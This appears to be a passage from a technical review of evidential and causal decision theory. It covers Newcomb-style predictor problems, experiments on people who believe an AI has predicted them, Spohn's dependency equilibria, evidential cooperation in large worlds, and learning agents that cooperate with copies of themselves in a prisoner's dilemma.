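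The last row is also close to what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, where R is above one half, but they don't know which. If they have no other information, each should think that the majority matches their own choice with probability R. Neal uses this case against the argument that one-boxers end up richer. In any one population, either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

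An evidentialist can answer by comparing populations. Suppose R is 0.8 and there are many towns of equal size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Four fifths of all one-boxers live in towns where the boxes are full, so one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Within each town, however, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. The agent doesn't know which kind of town it lives in, and EDT and CDT disagree about whether it should treat its choice as information about which kind it is.

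### Learning what the observed agent did

The advantage of one-boxing disappears once the agent learns what the observed agent chose. If the observed agent took one box, the million is there, and the agent gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. If the observed agent took both, the agent gets $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. In either case d is zero, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

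The agent knows all this in advance. John Pollock argued from a similar case, in which a gene reveals the prediction, that someone who would take both boxes whatever a test for the gene showed should take both without the test. Neal agrees. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the agent faces different problems before and after it learns the result, because its act is evidence about the box only before the test. That reply is consistent, but it implies that the agent would pay to avoid information. If the agent expects to learn the observed agent's choice and then take both boxes, its expected payoff is $500,000 + $1,000 = $501,000. Without the information it expects $666,667, so it would pay up to about $165,667 not to find out.

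An agent can also learn the prediction without seeing the observed choice. Neal discusses a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues in which a predictor asks a student only whether she studies philosophy. She does, and her classmates have just scoffed at a contestant who took one box. She can infer that the predictor expects her to take both, so she knows before deciding that the opaque box is empty. An EDT agent in her position would therefore take both.

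Neal works out how a predictor could use such categories and still leave participants uncertain. Suppose 80% of people belong to a first group, in which 5% take one box, and 20% to a second, in which 55% do. A predictor that always fills the box for the second group, and does so 13.9% of the time for the first, correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. A participant who doesn't know which group they are in should value one box at about 770,000 and both at about 231,000, because their choice is evidence about their group. If they know their group and the predictor's method, their choice gives them no further evidence about whether the box is full. A participant who knows only their group may still have good reason to expect an accurate prediction, because their choice is evidence about what others in the group do.

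### A predictor that knows how the agent reasons

Suppose the predictor also knows that agents like this one follow EDT. It can make the calculation above without watching anyone, conclude that the agent will take one box, and put the million in the opaque box. The agent can follow this reasoning too, and if it then treats the million as already there, it will prefer both boxes. A predictor that anticipates this will leave the opaque box empty.

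As in the crowd example, the mistake is to treat an expectation based on the agent's own reasoning as an observation. The two kinds of uncertainty from that example show the difference. In the first two rows below, the agent thinks similar agents nearly all make the same choice. In the last two, it has the equivalent of 10,000 observations.

| Prediction the agent starts from | Prior | EDT: one box / two boxes | Does the prediction remain correct? |
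|---|---|---|---|
| One box | α = 0.099, β = 0.001 | 999,091 / 91,000 | Yes |
| Two boxes | α = 0.001, β = 0.099 | 910,000 / 1,909 | No |
| One box | α = 9,900, β = 100 | 990,001 / 990,901 | No |
| Two boxes | α = 100, β = 9,900 | 10,099 / 10,999 | Yes |

So each case has one fixed point, which is one-boxing if the agent's confidence comes from its own reasoning and two-boxing if it comes from a long record.

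When people respond to the predictor's reputation, there can be several fixed points, or levels of accuracy that the predictor can achieve when people believe it has them. A predictor needs data on how people choose when they believe it is accurate, but it can't be accurate until it has the data. Neal's solution is for the predictor to lie at first. It tells a sample of people that it has some accuracy R, observes what they do, and tries other values of R until the claim matches the accuracy it can achieve. After that, it can tell the truth. Neal acknowledges that there might be no matching value above one half, since people might become less predictable each time the predictor claims less, but thinks this is unlikely.

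In the impersonal problem, Neal notes that more than one value may work. Suppose 20% of people take one box when they hear that R is 50%. The share rises steadily to 90% when they hear that R is 80%, and stays at 90% for higher values. Three claims are then correct:

- If the predictor claims 59%, then 41% take one box, and nobody gets the million.
- If it claims 72.5%, then 72.5% take one box, and everybody gets the million.
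- If it claims 90%, then 90% take one box, and everybody gets the million.

The people are the same in all three cases, so which prediction comes true depends on what the predictor tells them as well as how they reason.

### Announced forecasts

A predictor might announce the forecast itself before the agent chooses. In Newcomb's problem this amounts to making both boxes transparent. Which forecasts can be correct then depends on how the agent responds to them:

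| What the agent does | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Takes one box whatever it hears | One box |
| Takes both whatever it hears | Two boxes |
| Takes one if the opaque box is full, both if it is empty | Either |
| Takes both if the opaque box is full, one if it is empty | None |

An EDT agent is in the second row, because it knows what is in the box and gets $1,000 more by taking both. An accurate predictor must therefore announce that the agent will take both, and the agent leaves with $1,000. The same agent takes one box if the forecast is secret.

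In the third row, the predictor has control. *Embedded Agency* argues that if a predictor shares its forecast with the agent, either the predictor is inaccurate or it can steer the agent by choosing among the forecasts that would come true. Such steering is possible in Hofstadter's button game even if the players care only about money. A trusted announcer could tell all twenty players that nobody will push, in which case each gets $1,000, or that everyone will, in which case each gets $100. Either forecast would come true, so the announcer's accuracy alone doesn't show that it discovered anything about the players.

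### Forecasts the agent wants to falsify

An agent in the fourth row gains nothing by being contrary, but in Death in Damascus the traveller has good reason to prove the forecast wrong. With the payoffs used earlier, surviving is worth 100 and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 8. If Death announces that the traveller will stay in Damascus, and waits there, going is worth 92 and staying is worth 0. If Death announces Aleppo, staying is worth 100. So neither announcement can come true if the traveller believes it. If the forecast is secret, an EDT traveller stays, as before, so a forecast of "Damascus" is correct.

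Suppose Death instead announces that the traveller will stay with probability x. Death then goes to Damascus with that same probability. Staying is worth 100(1 − x) and going is worth 100x − 8, so the two are equal when x is 0.54. At that value the traveller has no reason to prove the forecast wrong, but also no particular reason to make it right, since any other probability of staying would be just as good.

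A traveller can do better against a secret forecast by tossing a coin. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) considers a fair coin whose outcome Death can't predict, and finds that EDT recommends tossing it. Death may correctly predict that the traveller will toss the coin, but still won't know where to wait. In the example above, the traveller survives half the time and makes the journey half the time, so tossing has an expected value of 50 − 4 = 46, compared with 10 for staying.

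Robert Nozick ruled out randomising in Newcomb's problem by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who does it. Neal finds the restriction unmotivated, but it matters less in Newcomb's problem because an EDT agent wants the predictor to foresee its choice. Scott Aaronson suggested a gentler rule, under which the predictor puts in the million with probability p if the agent takes one box with probability p. An EDT agent then sets p at 1 and a CDT agent sets it at 0, so neither randomises.

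### People who think an AI has predicted them

Several experiments have put people in front of a supposed predictor. Neal recounts one from 1992, in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had analysed their answers to earlier questions. Participants could take only the first box, which might contain 250 points, or also take a second, which held 20. The experimenters said that 92% of those who took only the first box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, taking one box yields 230 points on average and taking both yields 62.5. One box was the choice of 65% of the participants. The program did not exist, but the experimenters later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted about 70% of the choices. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse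 on others.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used an AI as the predictor and said nothing about its accuracy. They ran four online studies with 1,305 people in total. In the first two, Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. In the control groups, a random device determined what went in Box B.

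| Study | Supposed AI prediction: took one box | Random device: took one box |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Study 2, no interaction first (half of 601 people) | 45% | 15.3% |
| Study 2, interaction first (the other half) | 42% | 15.3% |

Some participants in the second study first answered eight questions from a chatbot, which then told them that it knew what they would do. This made no significant difference. Across the two studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39. In a third study, 303 people read about everyday situations, such as a firm that offers jobs only to candidates it expects to turn down other interviews. The share who gave up the sure benefit rose from 10.6% with no prediction to 26.7% with an AI predictor and 36.6% with a human expert, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

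Naito and Shirado infer that belief in a predictor moves people from causal towards evidential reasoning. They don't call this irrational, but they report that it reduced earnings by 10.7–42.9%. That is the average loss for everyone in the AI groups of the first two studies, where about 43% took one box. Each one-boxer gave up $1, out of a possible $4 if the AI had predicted one box or a possible $1 if it had predicted two. This calculation holds the prediction fixed, as CDT would. No AI predicted anything in these studies, so one-boxing could not have earned anyone more.

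The participants' estimates only partly support the inference. In the second study, people in the AI groups thought on average that the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one box only if that figure is above two thirds. At 62%, the expected payoff is $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for both. The gap is small, so people who reasoned evidentially but imprecisely might often take one box. But an evidential reasoner's choice should depend on how accurate they think the AI is, and one-boxers didn't rate it as significantly more accurate than two-boxers did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the groups differed instead in how closely they connected the action they expected to take with the one they took.

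Some participants' explanations fit neither theory. A few one-boxers said they expected the AI to predict that they would play safe, so they did the opposite. That would make sense against Death, but here Box B was empty if the AI predicted two boxes, so anyone who proved that prediction wrong by taking only Box B got nothing.

In the fourth study, 201 people made the same choice five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them the AI always predicted one box, and for the rest it always predicted two. One-boxing held steady in the first group and fell in the second, to 30.6% by the last round. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed, and Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for the second group is that people who found Box B empty every time, whatever they chose, had evidence that their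 choice was unrelated to its contents. Both EDT and CDT would then recommend taking the dollar.

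## Two evidential players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players in the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2 follow EDT. Ann needs to know how likely Bob is to cooperate given each of her acts, and Bob needs to know the same about Ann. If they have the same beliefs about the game, all these probabilities come from a single joint distribution over the four outcomes.

When one agent revised its act probabilities by Jeffrey conditioning, its EDT values stayed the same, but with two players, one player's revision can change the other's values. Suppose Ann and Bob both think there is a 37.5% chance that both will cooperate, a 37.5% chance that both will defect, and a 12.5% chance of each outcome in which only one cooperates. Each then has P(C | C) = 0.75 and P(C | D) = 0.25, so d is 1/2 and both are indifferent. Ann then leans towards cooperating, and both players come to think she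 will do so with probability 0.9. Her own conditional probabilities don't change, but Bob now thinks Ann will cooperate with probability 0.96 if he does and 0.75 if he doesn't. His d falls to about 0.21, so he prefers to defect. If he then leans towards defecting, Ann's conditional probabilities change too.

### Spohn's definition

A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' acts at which neither player has a reason to change what they do. Wolfgang Spohn, who argued in 1977 that deliberating agents have no probabilities for their own acts, thought of the concept in 1982 but dismissed it as nonsense. He later set it out in a long paper, *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), and a shorter one, *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). He wanted to show that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be rational.

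Let u(a, b) be Ann's payoff when she does a and Bob does b. The condition for Ann is that, for every act a that she performs with positive probability and every alternative a′,

Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b),

where the sums run over Bob's acts. Bob must meet the same condition. In other words, every act that a player might perform has the highest conditional expected utility. The probabilities don't describe players who toss coins. Spohn treats them as beliefs, and he reads the probability of Ann's act as what others believe about her.

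This first version fails in the most interesting case, where both players are certain to cooperate. Defecting then has probability zero, so the right-hand side is undefined. To fix this, Spohn considered using infinitesimal probabilities, taking conditional probabilities as basic, or using limits. He preferred the second option but chose limits because game theorists were used to them. In the official definition, a distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions converges to p, every distribution in the sequence gives every outcome a positive probability, and the inequality holds between the limits of its two sides.

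### The equilibria of the donation game

Mutual cooperation qualifies. Let the probability that both defect be ε, let each outcome in which only one player cooperates have probability ε², and let both cooperate the rest of the time. Then

P(C | C) = (1 − ε − 2ε²) / (1 − ε − ε²), which approaches 1

P(C | D) = ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε), which approaches 0.

As ε shrinks, the value of cooperating approaches 1 and the value of defecting approaches 0. Defection becomes rare, but a player who defects is still almost certain that the other has defected too.

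Mutual defection also qualifies. Let each player cooperate by mistake with probability ε, independently of the other. Both conditional probabilities are then ε, so cooperating is worth 2ε − 1 and defecting 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the two sequences give these values:

| Limit of the sequence | P(C \| C) | P(C \| D) | EDT: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.9998 / 0.0198 |
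| Both defect | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.98 / 0.02 |

These are in effect the shared and private slips discussed earlier. Each kind of slip supports only one of the two outcomes, but Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exist. Whether two particular players should cooperate depends on what each would infer from its own defection, which the definition does not specify.

The outcome in which Ann cooperates and Bob is certain to defect doesn't qualify, because Ann gets −1 and would get at least 0 by defecting, whatever Bob did.

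There are also equilibria in which each player might do either act. Both acts must then be equally good, which in this game means that d is exactly 1/2 for both players. Suppose each cooperates with probability x. This overall probability is an average of the two conditional ones:

x = x × P(C | C) + (1 − x) × P(C | D).

Setting P(C | C) = P(C | D) + 1/2 gives P(C | D) = x/2 and P(C | C) = (1 + x)/2. Both acts are then worth x.

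| x | Both cooperate | Only Ann / only Bob | Both defect | P(C \| C) / P(C \| D) | Value of either act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.045 / 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 / 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.045 / 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.95 / 0.45 | 0.9 |

These equilibria form a continuous line from mutual defection at x = 0 to mutual cooperation at x = 1. Skyrms's undecided agent, which settled at a probability of about 0.85, would be on this line if its partner were in the same state.

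Spohn found a second family in which the players differ. At one extreme, three outcomes each have probability 1/3: both cooperate, both defect, or only Bob cooperates. If Ann cooperates, she is sure that Bob does too, and gets 1. If she defects, Bob cooperates half the time, so she again expects 1. Bob expects 0 from either act. At the other extreme, the players' roles are swapped. From one extreme to the other, their expected payoffs add up to 1.

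So the players' beliefs and choices can be consistent with each other, but at infinitely many points. Most of these points are unstable, because the players are indifferent and have no reason to keep their current act probabilities. If d rose slightly above 1/2 for both players, both would prefer to cooperate.

### Nash and correlated equilibrium

Game theory already had a concept for players whose acts are correlated. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws an outcome from a joint distribution that both players know, and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. The three conditions on Ann's act a look very similar:

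Nash: Σ P(b) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b) × u(a′, b)

Correlated: Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a) × u(a′, b)

Dependency: Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are independent, so Ann's act is no evidence about Bob's. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator's instruction is evidence about Bob, but when Ann considers disobeying, she keeps the beliefs it gave her. Jeffrey's ratifiability test compares acts in the same way. In a dependency equilibrium, Ann changes her beliefs about Bob when she considers a different act.

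Suppose the mediator tells Ann to cooperate, and she concludes that Bob will cooperate with probability q. Obeying is worth 2q − 1 and disobeying is worth 2q, so she disobeys whatever q is. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of the donation game, as well as the only Nash equilibrium. Since correlation alone doesn't produce cooperation, an evidentialist who wants it has to let q depend on whether Ann obeys.

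The three concepts also differ in games where correlation helps. In Hawk and Dove, two mild players get 6 each, two aggressive players get nothing, and an aggressive player gets 7 against a mild one, who gets 2. If both players expect the same payoff, each can expect at most about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

Dependence can also make both players worse off. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus on players with "entangled" beliefs, describes a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose each player is certain that their choices will differ, whichever act it chooses. Both acts are then worth 0, so neither player has a reason to change, and certain failure to coordinate is an equilibrium.

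### How many equilibria a game has

Spohn and colleagues prove that no player can expect less in a dependency equilibrium than its security level, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the donation game this level is 0. They also prove that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. They know of no condition on a single outcome that is both necessary and sufficient for it to be a dependency equilibrium.

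The proof of the upper bound uses the same idea as the ε sequence. The players almost always produce the better outcome, and when they don't, they fall back on the old equilibrium. A player that departs from the better outcome therefore has evidence that the others have fallen back too, and can expect no more than the old equilibrium gave it. Game theorists know a similar result for repeated games, where the fallback is a punishment in later rounds, but here only the player's beliefs about the others deter it from departing.

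Spohn and colleagues conclude that individually rational players can always reach an outcome with no alternative that is better for everyone. But their rationality doesn't guarantee such an outcome, since the same players can also be rational in the High–Low game and get nothing.

Any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition, because the dependency condition reduces to the Nash condition when the players' slips are independent. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proved that every Nash equilibrium of a generic game is a dependency equilibrium, for any number of players. Generic games are all games except a negligible set whose payoffs satisfy certain exact equations.

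But they proved this for an altered definition. Their original definition required even acts the players never perform to be exactly as good, in the limit, as the acts they do perform. This excludes some obvious equilibria. Suppose Ann and another person want to go to a concert together. The one they are sure to attend is worth 2 to Ann, and no beliefs can make the other worth more than 1 to her, so this equilibrium fails the requirement. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) also notes that under this stricter definition, not every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

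Portakal and Windisch therefore let the numbers in the sequence be negative or even complex, so long as they converge to a genuine distribution. This restores the Nash equilibria but also admits some strange outcomes as equilibria, including the one in the prisoner's dilemma where one player cooperates and the other defects. In the donation game, the lone cooperator gets −1, and defecting would be equally good only if the other player then cooperated with a "probability" of −1/2. So an outcome can be an equilibrium in their sense even if no coherent beliefs support it.

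Larger games have even more dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) explains that the Nash equilibria of a generic game are isolated points, whereas its dependency equilibria belong to a high-dimensional set. For two players with two acts each, this set is usually a curve, like the lines of equilibria in the donation game. With three acts each, it has four dimensions. The paper studies an equilibrium concept between these two, in which a graph specifies which players' acts may depend on each other.

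### Reaching an equilibrium

If Ann and Bob already know the joint distribution, and know that each of them maximises conditional expected utility, then the distribution has to be a dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues prove this but call it trivial, since it assumes that the players' beliefs already agree. To explain how they might come to agree, they adapt Skyrms's models of deliberation, in which a player gradually revises its beliefs about everyone's acts. They consider three procedures:

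- The player raises the probability of any act whose conditional expected utility is above that player's current average.
- The player shifts probability towards each player's best acts.
- The player shifts probability towards joint outcomes in which every player's act is a best one.

According to their theorems, these procedures can settle only at dependency equilibria. None of them is guaranteed to settle, and none determines which equilibrium the players will reach if it does.

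The procedures that adjust each player's acts separately can also gradually destroy the dependence between the acts. The joint procedure avoids this. Spohn and colleagues compare it to keeping a record of how often each pair of acts has occurred, in real or imagined play, instead of recording only what the other player did. They think such records could explain how people's beliefs become entangled.

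A joint record is more informative, but least so where the case for cooperation needs evidence. If Ann and Bob have both cooperated in 99 rounds out of 100, they have at most one round from which to estimate P(C | D). If they know that their rare defections are private slips, d is close to zero however often their choices have matched.

### A common cause for two decisions

Spohn originally dismissed his equilibria because they seemed to require a causal loop. If Bob's act depends on Ann's and Ann's depends on Bob's, each act seems to cause the other. His answer relies on Hans Reichenbach's principle that if neither of two correlated events causes the other, they have a common cause. Spohn looked for that cause in the players' "decision situations", meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead them to act. Reflexive decision theory includes this state of mind in its model of the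 agent's situation, while ordinary decision models omit it.

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) explains the theory with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on whether they drink. By noon they have nothing to gain from drinking, so it seems that nobody who foresees this could form the intention.

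In Spohn's reflexive model, the decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the act of drinking. He then removes the decision to get an ordinary, reduced model, and represents the remaining link between the act and the reading by an arrow from the act to the reading, although the reading comes first. The arrow means that both come from one decision, not that drinking at noon changes a scan taken at midnight. An agent who maximises conditional expected utility in the reduced model will drink the toxin, and so can intend to.

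The same analysis applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor detects the agent's decision. The decision then causes both the act and the prediction, so the agent should take one box. Eells's version of the tickle defence also models the agent's state of mind, but in that model some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision, so an agent with full self-knowledge takes both boxes.

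Spohn regards his own theory as a form of CDT, because it doesn't count every correlation as relevant. He still recommends smoking in the smoking lesion case. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer independently of smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire and so wouldn't smoke.

This was a considerable change of mind for Spohn, who had defended taking both boxes since 1976. Like other causal theorists, he had said that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards irrationality, an answer he later found "self-pitying". He kept part of his 1977 view. The full reflexive model contains probabilities for the agent's acts, but the reduced model, which determines the best act, has none for the act being decided.

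Spohn acknowledges that the timing is the weak point. People usually hear about Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of them, too late for their decision to affect the prediction. He replies that a rational agent may have been committed to taking one box all along, just as most people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question.

Applying reflexive decision theory to the prisoner's dilemma raises another difficulty. In the toxin puzzle, the decision itself affects the scanner. Two prisoners in separate cells can't affect each other's decisions, so the link has to come from their past. Spohn and colleagues point out that the prisoners have had plenty of time to influence each other's attitudes during a long criminal career together. If each prisoner's commitment to cooperate helped produce the other's, the case resembles the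 toxin puzzle. But if some earlier factor merely shaped them both, it resembles the smoking lesion, which Spohn tells the agent to ignore. Two copies that have never interacted seem to be in that position, since they share only their origin. The theory therefore gives a causal theorist less reason to cooperate with a copy than with an old accomplice. An EDT agent doesn't need the distinction, because any common cause that its other knowledge doesn't screen off can make its act evidence about the other player's.

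### The fallacy of the twins

The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the argument for cooperating with a twin as a fallacy. His target is essentially Hofstadter's argument that rational players in the same position will choose alike and should therefore cooperate. Binmore grants that two such players may well choose alike. But he says this would follow from working out what is rational for each of them, so it can't be used at the start to rule out the outcomes in which they differ. Ann is free to defect whatever Bob does. If she considers all four outcomes, she finds that defecting is always better for her. Bob finds the same, so they choose alike by both defecting.

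Spohn makes a related criticism, although he accepts the conclusion that Binmore rejects. Spohn thinks it is too quick to argue for cooperation from the principle that players in the same situation act alike, since mutual defection also satisfies that principle. The principle also gives no support for cooperation when the players' situations differ.

An evidentialist can concede that common rationality doesn't by itself establish that d is high. EDT can still recommend that Ann cooperate when she gives all four outcomes positive probability, provided that her cooperation makes Bob's sufficiently more likely. She doesn't have to think she controls Bob either. Binmore's argument compares her acts while holding Bob's fixed, which is the CDT comparison, so it can't show that an agent who rejects that comparison has made a mistake. Spohn and colleagues add that game theorists often commit a fallacy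 of their own by inferring that, since two players don't influence each other, neither's act is evidence about the other's.

Binmore's objection does succeed against an agent that takes d to be 1 merely because both players are rational. Suppose Ann and Bob would each cooperate whatever they believed about the other, and both are convinced that if one defected, the other would too. They cooperate, and everything they observe fits that belief, but it is false, because Bob would have cooperated even if Ann had defected. Mutual cooperation can therefore rest on a mistaken belief about a defection that never happens, and the definition of a dependency equilibrium doesn't exclude this.

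Binmore explains everyday cooperation by repetition, since people who expect to meet again can punish each other for defecting. Spohn and colleagues reply that the theorems behind this explanation assume highly idealised, indefinitely repeated games and don't make clear what a player thinks in any single round. They suggest that a long shared history might instead entangle people's beliefs, giving each person a reason to cooperate in the present round.

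### Choosing one equilibrium

Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami proposed a similar concept, "consistent evidential equilibrium", in 2015. Each player has a function from its own strategy to the probabilities of the others' acts, and maximises conditional expected utility. Each function must correctly predict what the others do when everyone follows their best strategy. According to Spohn and colleagues, this amounts to a dependency equilibrium when there are two players. With three or more, the concepts differ, because al-Nowaihi and Dhami's functions treat the other players as independent of one another. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also interpret their concept as a mental shortcut that people use when they are unsure about others, whereas Spohn claims that the players are fully rational.

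*Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* sketches another generalisation of Nash equilibrium, in which players cooperate because they believe they are similar, not because they predict each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that every dependency equilibrium can be expressed as a correlated version of the paper's own equilibrium for learning agents.

The perfect-prediction approach assumes much more and gets a more definite answer. Pauschitz, Moseley and Fourny (2026) use it to model quantum experiments as games in *Extending Quantum Theory with AI-Assisted Deterministic Game Theory*. They assume that the players predict each other correctly in every possible world, so that if a player had chosen differently, the others would have predicted that instead. In games without ties or other special coincidences among the payoffs, there is at most one such equilibrium,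 and no other outcome is better for everyone. The donation game is symmetric, so a unique equilibrium would have to treat the players alike. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection do so, and both players prefer mutual cooperation, so any equilibrium must be mutual cooperation. But a game may have no such equilibrium, and few real players could satisfy the assumption of perfect prediction.

Without perfect prediction, the players must find some other way to select an equilibrium. In the donation game, mutual cooperation is the obvious choice, because both players prefer it to every other dependency equilibrium, apart from the extreme ones that give one of them just as much. The choice is less obvious when the players want different things, as they do in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, represents ECL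 as a bargaining problem among a very large number of players in separate universes. Each player has a type, which specifies its values and its circumstances, and knows its own type but not the others'. If players of the same type act alike and their contributions simply add up, the expected utility of a player of type t is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where n is the number of players, p(t′ | t) is the probability that another player has type t′, and u(t′, t) is how much a player of type t′ contributes to the values of type t. When n is large, what a player does for its own values in its own universe hardly matters. Almost everything depends on what the others do, and therefore on which types the player expects them to have.

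A simple case shows how sensitive the gains are to these beliefs. Suppose there are two types, every player has the same resources, and the benefit to either set of values is the square root of what a player spends on it. Let q be the probability that another player has the other type. If both types spend the same share on each other's values, the best arrangement is as follows:

| q | Share spent on the other type's values | Gain over no cooperation |
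|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As q falls, each player spends less on the other and has less reason to expect a partner who benefits them, so the gain falls roughly in proportion to the square of q. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

Treutlein extends dependency equilibrium to this setting and proves a version of the upper bound. Any compromise that leaves every type at least as well off as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This confirms that evidential players could cooperate, but a huge range of compromises qualify, and the concept provides no way to choose between them.

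Treutlein shows that unless the cooperators all maximise the same weighted sum of their values, as Oesterheld recommended, some other compromise would be better for everyone. Oesterheld suggested setting the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. Treutlein objects that this can leave some players worse off than if they had refused to cooperate. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the compromise with the largest product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. For example, if two players divide 10 units and would each get nothing without an agreement, they get 5 each. If one of them would get 4 without an agreement, that player gets 7 and the other gets 3.

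The answer therefore depends on what happens without an agreement, but ECL involves no negotiations that could break down. One could assume that everyone would pursue their own values, or that they would act to strengthen their bargaining positions, as if carrying out threats. Treutlein shows that using such threats as the starting point can lead to a compromise that is worse for some players than a Nash equilibrium but is still a dependency equilibrium.

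A group of players might also do better by leaving the general compromise and making a separate one. If contributions add up, as Treutlein assumes, there is always a compromise that no group would want to leave, provided each group expects the outsiders to respond in the way that is worst for it without passing up benefits to themselves. If the outsiders would instead return to a Nash equilibrium, there may be no stable compromise.

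Players in separate universes can't discuss which compromise to adopt, so each has to guess which one the others will find most natural. Treutlein suggests that the axioms behind the Nash solution might make it stand out. An agent that guesses differently could be strongly correlated with the others in its willingness to compromise and still work for a mixture of values that none of the others has chosen.

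## Learning agents that predict themselves and each other

A dependency equilibrium specifies which beliefs are consistent with each other, but not how players come to have them. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues describe agents that learn such beliefs from experience. Each agent starts with a prior over complete descriptions of the world, including the agent itself, and updates it on everything it does and sees. It then chooses its acts by EDT.

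### One model for acts and observations

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a prior over environments, each of which specifies what the agent will observe after each act. It learns which environment it is in only from its observations. The agents in this framework instead have a prior over what Meulemans and colleagues call universes. A universe, or world, specifies both how the agent behaves and how its surroundings, which may include other agents, respond. The agent's own act can therefore be evidence about which world it is in.

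Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, every player independently cooperates 90% of the time, and in the other, 10% of the time. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first world rises to 0.9, so the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that probability is 0.18. The strength of dependence d is therefore 0.64, and the agent cooperates in the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2. The two players' acts are uncorrelated within each world, so the correlation comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, as it did with the unknown cooperation rate in a crowd. Meulemans and colleagues use an example with this structure to show what goes wrong if the agent splits each world into an agent and an environment and updates only on observations. It then gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating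 whatever it does itself, so it defects.

In general, let w(λ | h) be the weight of world λ after a history h of acts and observations. When the agent considers an act a, it revises the weight to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the act in that world and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average over all worlds. It then predicts its next observation e:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a).

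The average ρ(a | h) is also the agent's prediction of its own act. The agent divides by this probability, so it can't be zero for any act. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a "grain of uncertainty". An agent can meet it by including one world in which all acts and observations are random.

They give two reasons for using EDT here. It allows similar agents to cooperate, and current AI models already estimate conditional probabilities but don't easily represent interventions.

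### One decision in the copy dilemma

In the main example, two agents with the same prior play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and see each other's acts after each round. The payoffs are those of the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, plus one point for each player, so an agent cooperates when d is above 1/2. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to fear retaliation. The agents are copies, but they don't know it.

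Here is the fourth round, with convenient numbers, after both agents have defected three times:

1. **The prior.** The agent began with a probability α = 0.2 that the other player follows the same policy as itself. Otherwise, it thinks, the two policies are independent draws from one pool of deterministic policies. A tenth of the pool, by weight, never cooperates with a player who always defects. Of the rest, half would first cooperate in round 1, a quarter in round 2, an eighth in round 3, and so on.
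2. **The update on the past.** A policy from the pool defects three times in a row with probability 0.2125. If the players share a policy, one draw explains the record. If they don't, it takes two, which has probability 0.2125² ≈ 0.045. The probability that the other player is a copy therefore rises from 0.2 to about 0.54.
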